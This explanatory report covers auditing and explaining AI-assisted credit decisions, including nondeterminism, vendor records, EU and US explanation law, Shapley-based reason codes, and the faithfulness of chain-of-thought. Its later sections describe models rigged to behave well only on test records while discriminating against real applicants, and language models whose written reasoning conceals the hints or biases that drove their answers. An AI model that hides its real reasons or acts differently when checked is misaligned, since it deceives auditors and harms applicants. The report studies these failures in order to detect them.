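Some of this variation is intentional, because language models usually choose each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer should never change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this in which a large model was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All were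 identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI companies process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but occasionally they change which token is most probable, and everything after that token may change too. So the income figure the lender gets from a bank statement could depend on how busy its supplier was at the time.

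The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a set of requests in a separate test. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, whose extra computing time depends on how many requests need exact repetition. It could suit a lender that runs its own model and needs exact repetition only for income figures, not for letters.

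Customers of a hosted model have less control. They can sometimes fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this doesn't remove the numerical differences. Hardware also affects the output, and users often can't control it, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). OpenAI's *Advanced usage* recommends tracking a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company changes its set-up. The fingerprint is worth logging, but Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company has removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

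*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks. At temperature zero, two small models gave the same output every time, while the largest, with 120 billion parameters, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs (95% interval 3.5% to 36%). The paper advises against using models of that size for regulated work. But the model in the Feynman experiment was almost twice as large and became perfectly consistent after the calculations changed, so size is probably not the cause of the inconsistency.

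Their distinction between different wording and different facts is more useful to the lender. They count a factual difference when two answers cite different sources or give numbers more than 5% apart. Two readings of a bank statement with different wording but the same income are equivalent for scoring. But the 5% tolerance is too generous for this use, because a small change in income near a cut-off could move p from 0.199 to 0.201.

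A replay therefore can't replace the stored output, but it can show whether the output was stable. Suppose staff run the declined applicant's statement through the system 20 times. If 14 runs give $2,850 and six give $3,400, the refusal may have depended on chance, and someone should read the statement. If all 20 give $2,850, the figure looks stable, although as many as 14% of runs could still give something else, and the figure could be consistently wrong.

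### When the supplier retires the model

Replays are possible only while the model is available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model from its own platforms on November 30. If the lender had used that model, a complaint in December about a November decision would have come too late for a replay. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the model's trained parameters) and hopes to make old models available again, but that doesn't help with a current complaint.

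OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, but preview versions may get as little as two weeks. Some developers may be able to pay for continued access on dedicated servers.

A replay that runs without errors may still be using the wrong model. According to its *Retired models policy*, Databricks planned to redirect requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 19, 2026. An auditor who replayed a Gemini 3.6 Flash decision after that date would get a normal answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lender should log the version it requested and, if the supplier reports one, the version actually used.

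When a supplier announces that it will retire a model, the lender can use the notice period to rerun all disputed cases and a random sample of others, and store the results. It can't do this for complaints it hasn't received yet, so the original output is still the most important evidence.

### Evidence that only the supplier has

In many companies, the evidence is incomplete even before a model is retired. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot explain that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often doesn't hold the necessary evidence. The software vendor, the cloud company and the model's provider may each hold some of it. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the configuration that produced a particular result.

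Suppose the lender buys a bank-statement reader instead of building its own. It sends the vendor a statement and receives an income figure. If the vendor edits the reader's prompt and the figures fall, the lender declines more applicants, but its own records don't show the edit. It can't explain the lower figures to applicants.

Contracts can reduce this problem. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for buying AI in 2023 and later released a version aligned with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* explains that the clauses require automatic logging, record-keeping and technical documentation. They are written for public bodies, but JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private companies can adapt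 individual clauses.

The clauses may not be specific enough. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells criticised record-keeping terms that referred to the "state of the art" without setting a minimum standard. A vendor could satisfy such a term without logging the prompt version. The lender would do better to name the records it needs.

| Contract term | What it would let the lender find out |
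|---|---|
| Each answer comes with the model version, prompt version and a request number | Which configuration produced the income figure |
| The vendor announces changes 30 days ahead, or the same day in an emergency, including changes to prompts and filters | Whether a change coincided with a rise in declines |
| The vendor keeps a log of each request for an agreed period and supplies it within five working days | What the vendor's software did to the statement and the answer |
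| The vendor offers reruns for a year after it retires a version | Whether the figure was stable |
| The vendor gets the same terms from its own suppliers | Whether a change further up the chain was responsible |

A lender of this size probably can't get all of these terms from a large AI company, and reruns of retired models may cost more than they are worth. But it can choose vendors partly by the records they provide, and it can route every request through its own software, which records what goes out and what comes back. Those records show when the answers start to change, though they don't reveal the vendor's hidden prompt.

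The vendor's logs are useful even when the lender's own are complete, because someone else wrote them. In one of the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the AI company's stored copies matched the outside record exactly. If the lender and its vendor recorded different outputs for the same request number, at least one record is wrong.

### Privacy, deletion and storage

At 200 KB per application, the lender's trail grows by 2 GB a month, or 72 GB in three years. Ordinary cloud storage for that amount costs a few dollars a month. If scanned statements average 5 MB per application, they add 50 GB a month, which is still cheap to store. Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to store less. A bank statement can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and family problems, and it contains information about the people the account holder paid.

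Redacting sensitive details reduces the harm if someone steals the file, but it can destroy evidence. Account numbers are probably safe to remove, but if the language model used payers' names to tell a salary from a gift, reviewers can't use a copy without those names to check whether it was right. The lender could keep a redacted copy for everyday use and an encrypted original that few employees can open.

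Documents are hard to delete from a store designed to prevent deletion. If the chain's hashes cover the bank statement directly, an auditor can't recalculate them after the lender erases the statement. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling agents' permissions, avoids this by including only a hash of the content in the chain and storing the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the erasure, so the chain remains valid. The lender could also encrypt each applicant's documents with a separate key, so that deleting the key makes the copies in its backups unreadable too.

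Hashes of short or predictable data give little privacy. Someone who found the hash of a monthly income could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $20,000 and look for a match, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the lender keeps the number secret and deletes it with the document.

*aiAuthZ* never deletes the entries themselves. That could be a problem for the lender, because an entry with a score and an application number is still personal data as long as the number can be linked to a name. If the lender starts a new chain each month, it can delete each chain once all its entries have reached the end of their retention period, without affecting later chains.

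### A reconstruction drill

The lender can test its audit trail by trying to reconstruct real decisions before anyone disputes them. Once a quarter, an internal auditor chooses 60 decisions at random. An employee who has never worked with the system then tries to reconstruct them without help from engineers, and the auditor notes how long each case takes. The limit is two working days per case, the same as for a complaint.

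The auditor should draw the sample from the posting firm's delivery list, because a sample drawn from the trail cannot include decisions missing from it.

| Claim about the decision | The employee marks it as supported if |
|---|---|
| The trail contains it | The delivery number leads to exactly one decision |
| The stored inputs are the ones the system used | The documents match their hashes, and the extracted income is the one in the score event |
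| The score follows from the inputs | The same version of the scoring model returns the same p to three decimal places |
| The system had authority | Every referral rule has a result, the outcome matches the boundary, and someone approved the cut-offs, models and prompts beforehand |
| The applicant received this letter | The posting firm's copy has the same hash |

When a reviewer decided the case, authority also depends on the reviewer's entry. Following Zhao, the reviewer marks a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. If it is undecidable, the reviewer also needs to note which record is missing. For example, if the reviewer can't find an approval, the claim that it was given is contradicted only if the approval log is complete for that period. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, because the approval may have existed and been lost.

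Suppose 293 of the 300 claims are supported, six are undecidable and one is contradicted. An overall score of 98% would make the result look better than it is. All six undecidable claims concern the system's authority, because nobody stored the text of a prompt. That affects 6 of the 60 decisions, or 10% (95% interval about 5% to 20%). At that rate, 500 to 2,000 decisions a month would have the same gap. The contradicted claim is an automatic refusal at p = 0.19, so the lender has to reopen that case and search the audit trail for others like it. Even if all 300 claims had been supported, up to about 5% of decisions could still have a fault that the sample missed.

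The drill also needs a check on the employee's judgment. Zhao hasn't tested the three marks but proposes planting known violations, deleting some fields or records, and counting the correct and incorrect answers. The auditor could do this in a copy of the trail by changing a few scores, removing the last ten entries and deleting one prompt. Marking a claim as supported when the evidence is missing is a worse mistake than marking it as undecidable, because the lender might enter a dispute relying on a record it doesn't have.

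## Explaining the output of a scoring model

A complete audit trail lets the hypothetical lender prove that its model returned a particular score, but the applicant usually wants to know why the score was so high. EU law and US consumer credit law entitle many applicants to an answer, but they require quite different kinds of answer.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading EU case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

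CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. Its earlier disclosures included a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that CK couldn't understand from these disclosures how the company had arrived at the score. That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city thought the company had done enough, although CK had received nothing new since the ruling.

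CK challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer. CK had good reason to check it, because the information CK had received suggested very good credit, while the refusal was based on a profile that listed CK as unable to pay €10 a month.

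On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the actual profile differed from the result CK had been given, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

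A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that the Court interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court still had to do that.

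The expert's list would have let CK check the calculation, though perhaps not understand it. The short explanation the Court of Justice prefers is easier to understand, but the recipient can't tell whether it is true. People can see and correct their own data under a separate right, but usually only authorities and courts will be able to compare an explanation with the model. The lender will need its stored calculations for that comparison.

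### Specific reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that its decision followed internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so stating that p was above 0.20 is not enough.

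The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored", and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. But the lender can't leave out a main reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks strange.

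The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. For the 1,500 automatic declines, they must come from the score. The 2,500 referred cases fall into what the commentary calls a "gray band", so if a reviewer refuses one, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. Disclosing the key factors that accompany a credit score doesn't satisfy the lender's duty.

The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Another method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

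The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In the second, it warned that lenders often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the official sample forms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

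The duty still applies because the circulars did not create it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains that such guidance has no legal force of its own (NCLC (2025)). The CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once without criticising their content, and the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change. The CFPB also announced that it was reducing its enforcement, so it may be less likely to contact a lender that sends vague letters, but those letters would still break the rules.

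Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026. The new rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the sections on adverse action notices and record retention did not change. It also describes a lawsuit to annul the rule, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the outcome.

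An accurate reason for a credit denial can still reveal a legal problem. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. If a denial letter correctly gives "rental history" as the reason, compliance still has to check whether that input is a proxy for information the lender is not allowed to use.

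### Dividing a score between two inputs

Suppose another invented applicant gets p = 0.32. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the scoring model has only two inputs: credit utilisation (U), the share of available card credit in use, and short credit history (H). The average applicant's p is 0.08, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 0.24.

One approach is to start with the average applicant's inputs and substitute this applicant's own.

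| Inputs taken from this applicant | p |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.08 |
| U | 0.20 |
| H | 0.14 |
| U and H | 0.32 |

If the lender substitutes U first, U adds 0.12. If it substitutes H first, U adds 0.18, because the model treats heavy card use as more worrying when the history is short. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by averaging an input's contribution over all possible orders. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is:

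φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the comparison group. The second bracket is therefore what input i adds once the inputs in S are in place, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs, both weights are one half:

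- U: ½ × (0.20 − 0.08) + ½ × (0.32 − 0.14) = 0.15
- H: ½ × (0.14 − 0.08) + ½ × (0.32 − 0.20) = 0.09

The shares add up to 0.24, and the main reason is utilisation.

The number of combinations doubles with each added input. A model with 20 inputs has about a million, so software usually estimates the shares or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Grouping the inputs also reduces the number of combinations. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses six groups, which need 64 calculations for each record in the comparison group. With 50 such records per applicant, the lender's 1,500 automatic declines would take 4.8 million calculations a month, which a computer can easily handle.

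Grouping also prevents impossible records. Utilisation is the card balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three figures would make them inconsistent. But the share then belongs to the whole group, so the lender still has to work out whether to name the balance, the limit or the utilisation.

### A different comparison, a different reason

Now compare the same applicant with people who just passed, meaning those with p slightly below 0.20.

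| Inputs taken from this applicant | p, compared with the average applicant | p, compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| U | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| H | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| U and H | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The new shares are:

- U: ½ × (0.22 − 0.18) + ½ × (0.32 − 0.26) = 0.05
- H: ½ × (0.26 − 0.18) + ½ × (0.32 − 0.22) = 0.09

The main reason is now the short history, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. People who just passed also use their cards heavily, so this applicant's utilisation no longer stands out much.

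The two comparisons correspond to the two methods in the CFPB's commentary, and both seem to be allowed. The commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional points system, so applying them to Shapley values is an extension. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a comparison near the cut-off, because the notice is meant to explain why the lender refused this person instead of approving them. That seems right for the lender too, although applicants in its "just passed" group only avoided automatic refusal and still went to a reviewer.

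The choice of comparison group hardly matters in practice when a model has two inputs, because the letter can name both, but when there are 20 inputs and the letter has room for only four, that choice can determine which reasons the applicant never sees.

Describing the comparison group as "people who just passed" isn't precise enough, because the choice of people within that group can change the main reason for a decline. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and 53% utilisation. Against a broad sample of people who just passed, the main reason was delinquency. Against only those whose payment problems were more like the applicant's, the main reason was revolving credit, the group of inputs that includes utilisation. Average utilisation in that narrower group was 27%.

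The broad sample is probably safer for a notice. If the lender compares someone who missed payments only with others who missed payments, the missed payments largely disappear from the explanation. Whichever comparison group the lender chooses, it should define the group in its policy and store the group's version number with every decision so that the reasons can be recalculated later.

### What would have changed the result

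A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. Suppose the applicant with p = 0.32 owes $8,500 on cards with a total limit of $10,000, so utilisation is 85%, compared with 30% for the average applicant. If p falls in a straight line from 0.32 at 85% utilisation to 0.14 at 30%, it reaches 0.20 two-thirds of the way, at about 48%. The lender could write: "If your card balance had been $4,800, we would not have declined your application automatically."

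This is much more useful than "credit utilisation", and it is the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested. But the lender can't promise approval, because an application with p = 0.20 goes to a reviewer. Even at average utilisation, p would be 0.14, far above the 0.046 limit for automatic approval. The lender may also have changed its model or cut-offs by the time the applicant tries again.

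The statement is also true only if nothing else changes. If the applicant borrows $3,700 elsewhere to pay down the cards, the new account could shorten the average age of their accounts and raise p again. Or they could persuade the card company to raise the limit to $17,700, which would reduce utilisation to 48% and improve the score, although they would still owe $8,500.

There is usually more than one true counterfactual. This applicant's p would also be 0.20 with an average credit history and the same card balance. The lender could therefore tell them to repay $3,700 or to wait several years, but the first would be more helpful. Vaguer advice such as "reduce utilisation" can be wrong, because if this applicant reduces it only to the level of people who just passed, p falls to 0.26 and they are still automatically refused.

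The usual advice to lower credit utilisation can be wrong for some people. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulated data so that, for some people with very new credit files and low utilisation, default risk rises as utilisation falls. Real data may not contain this effect, but a flexible model can learn such patterns. The lender should calculate each counterfactual by running the model on the changed record, not by copying a standard sentence.

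### Why explanations disagree

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The review argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. The lender's two comparison groups are an example. But a method is unstable if it gives different answers on different runs with the same settings.

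Inputs that tend to occur together cause another kind of disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the inputs don't interact in the model. Suppose a model uses only utilisation, not the number of cards, and returns 0.30 for heavy card users and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of all applicants are heavy users, and they are the only people with many cards.

For a heavy user, a method that substitutes each input separately attributes the whole 0.10 difference from the average to utilisation. Another method fills in missing inputs from similar people. Because people with many cards tend to be heavy users, it attributes 0.05 each to utilisation and the number of cards. That split may be useful for studying borrowers, but a letter based on it would name the number of cards, which the model never scored, and the CFPB's commentary doesn't allow that. The lender has to know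 which method its software uses.

Two models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. When one model was built from decision trees and the other was linear, 87.6% of pairs differed on at least one. The explanations may all be correct, because the models work differently. But if a lender makes decisions with a tree model and takes its reasons from a simpler model because the two usually agree on the outcome, those reasons may not be the ones behind the decision.

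Tests of which explanation is more faithful also give conflicting results, so they don't settle these disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues give an example close to the lender's problem. A short history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's score by 4 units, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. The Shapley shares are 2 each for history and utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries.

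One common test measures how much of the score the named factors reproduce alone. Another measures how far the score falls when someone removes them. Applied to this example, they prefer different letters:

| Reasons in the letter | Units these factors produce alone | Units that disappear if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 3 | 7 |

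If the utilisation figure is a mistake by the credit bureau, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other factor except the history. But an applicant who received the first letter would have no reason to check the figure. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also incomplete. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter.

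The lender should probably rank reasons by Shapley share but add any factor whose correction alone would have avoided the refusal, up to a total of four reasons. This gives applicants a better chance of finding errors. Compliance should still check that the results are close to those of one of the CFPB's two methods.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Shanklin and colleagues note earlier research which found that, when several explanations are defensible, companies can select ones that are hard to contest. In the example with two inputs, the comparison with people who just passed makes the short history the main reason. Few applicants would dispute that, but they might well find an error in a card balance. A lender could therefore choose the comparison group for each applicant to avoid disputes, without saying anything false.

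A model can also be built to hide its bias from explanation methods. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, test a model on artificial records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that recognised such records and gave unbiased results on them, while making biased decisions about real people. The explanations often failed to show the bias.

In the two-input example, a dishonest supplier can distort the explanation by changing only two outputs. The Shapley calculation against the average applicant uses two artificial records, one with the applicant's U and the average H, and one with the applicant's H and the average U. The model's true outputs for these records are 0.20 and 0.14. If the supplier's software detects the records and returns 0.10 and 0.24 instead, utilisation's share falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and history's rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The shares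 still add up to 0.24, and every real applicant gets the same score as before.

The lender could catch this by comparing pairs of real past applicants who are nearly identical except in their utilisation. If their scores differ by much more than the explanations suggest, something is wrong. An independent tester with access to the model's code could find the trick more directly, which is a good reason to ask for that access in the supplier's contract.

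### The case for simpler models

Many of these problems disappear if the lender uses a model that people can read. In a scorecard, the traditional tool of consumer lending, each input earns a set number of points regardless of the other inputs, so the order of substitution doesn't matter and staff can work out the reasons for a score by subtraction.

Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also argued that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the inputs are meaningful and well structured. Credit data are largely of this kind.

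The usual argument for complex models is that they can account for combinations of inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a scorecard gives 85% credit utilisation the same weight whether the borrower has a 15-year file with no missed payments or a two-year file with recent missed payments. Models built from many decision trees can treat the two cases differently, and if that makes them more accurate, the lender will refuse fewer people who would have repaid. A scorecard with hundreds of inputs may also be hard to understand.

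A simpler model still requires a choice of comparison group, and that choice can change which factor shows the larger shortfall. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for utilisation and 5 for history, where more points are better. All applicants average 40 and 25, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in utilisation. People who just passed average 18 and 22, so compared with them the larger shortfall is in history. A readable scoring model also can't show why the language model read someone's income as $2,850.

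The lender can measure the benefit of the complex model by testing both models on old loans that weren't used to build either one. Replacing a borrower who defaults with one who repays gains the lender $6,000, because it avoids a $5,400 loss and earns $600. If the complex model leads to ten such replacements a month, the lender gains $60,000, which would pay for a lot of work on explanations. If it leads to only one, the $6,000 probably wouldn't cover the extra checking, and the scorecard is the better choice. The lender should start with the scorecard and switch only if the test shows a clear benefit. It could also try a model that allows only a few pairs of inputs to interact, because staff can still plot and inspect those interactions.

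### Checking the reason codes

Reason codes are the short labels, such as "length of credit history", that the lender's software selects for each letter. Compliance can test them without understanding every detail of the model. Most of the checks can run on all 1,500 automatic declines each month rather than on a sample.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the reasons from the stored inputs, model version and comparison group | The letter gives different reasons |
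| Add up the shares | The total differs from the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison group's |
| Change each named input while holding unrelated inputs fixed | The model's score never moves |
| Repeat the calculation with the same settings | The top four reasons change |
| Use both of the CFPB's comparison groups | Many letters would name different reasons |
| Correct one factor at a time | A factor missing from the letter would have avoided the refusal |
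| Run the software on a test model that uses only credit history | Any other reason appears |
| Compare refusals by reviewers with their notes | The letter gives only reasons from the score |

A failure in the first check is an error that the lender has to correct. Compliance also needs to know how often the two comparison groups give different results, although a difference is not an error. If the main reason changes in 300 of the 1,500 cases, the choice of group affects one letter in five, and someone with authority should approve that choice in writing before the lender sends more letters.

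The lender should also test whether the reasons stay the same when the model is retrained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a suitable test, in which 100 models of credit-card default were trained from different random starting points and compared on how they ranked the inputs. Ten models would be enough for a first look. If the main reason for a refusal changes from one model to the next, the letter can still be accurate about the model in use, but staff shouldn't tell the applicant that the reason it gives is the main problem with their finances.

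None of these checks can detect a wrong input. If the language model misses half of an applicant's earnings, "income" may be an accurate reason for a refusal that should not have happened. The lender can make such mistakes easier to find by printing the figure next to the reason, for example "Income: we used $2,850 a month." Regulation B doesn't require this, but the applicant is most likely to notice that the figure is wrong.

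## Explanations written by language models

The hypothetical lender's language model put one applicant's income at $2,850 a month. Before giving the figure, it wrote that it had left out a regular transfer of $550 because the money looked like a gift from a relative. The applicant complains that the money was wages. A complaints handler might record the model's sentence as the reason for the figure, but nobody knows yet whether it was the reason.

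A language model can give three kinds of account of its output:

- **Written reasoning**, often called a chain of thought, comes before the answer. The sentence about the gift is an example.
- **A justification** comes afterwards, when someone asks for one. The complaints handler might ask weeks later why the model left out the transfer.
- **A citation** points to a source, such as the line of the bank statement that shows the transfer.

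Even researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the explanation

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers test the model's explanation by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

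The lender could run this test on 200 old bank statements, choosing ones for which the model returns the same income each time it reads the statement. It adds to each a note from an accountant giving a figure 20% too high. Suppose the model adopts the accountant's figure in 40 cases and mentions the note in 30 of them. The acknowledgement rate is then 75% (95% interval 60% to 86%). The other 160 cases provide no evidence about faithfulness because the note had no effect. The 40 changed figures should worry the lender more than the 10 missing mentions, since applicants could apparently raise the income the model returns by attaching a note. The lender can count the changed figures without relying on the model's explanations.

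In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions for language models, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested cues on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

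Young then tested 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in 41,832 runs, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for hints from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for claims that the model had chosen the same answer before.

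These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The lender therefore shouldn't quote a published rate as if it applied to its own system.

People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In about two-thirds of them, the visible answer did not acknowledge the hint. The model acknowledged it only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and not at all in 11.8%.

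### Unmentioned influences on loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test without planted answers. Seven language models acted as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Each application came in two versions that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. The researchers looked for features that changed the models' decisions but rarely appeared in their stated reasons.

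Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Another AI model wrote the variations, and some may have changed more than the intended feature, but the pattern is worrying for any organisation that lets a language model decide. It would be safer to have the model extract facts and then apply a written rule or a tested scoring model to them.

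Newer models do not clearly write better explanations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving.

A hint test also catches only one kind of failure. To check for others, developers can damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, which tests whether the model depended on what it wrote. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance falls, the exact wording may have carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of such tests, so a lender using one of their models can't find them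 all in the supplier's published documents.

### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning is much more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models clues to maths problems they couldn't otherwise solve, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. Some clues were puzzles that the model could solve only by writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

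The models often failed to mention easy clues. Even then, a second AI model could usually tell from the reasoning that the first had used a clue. Across all clues, it caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. METR had designed its prompts to make the models use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that an explanation omitting a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its experiments, small models answered the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases. But when the hint was in the question's metadata, further attempts made little difference.

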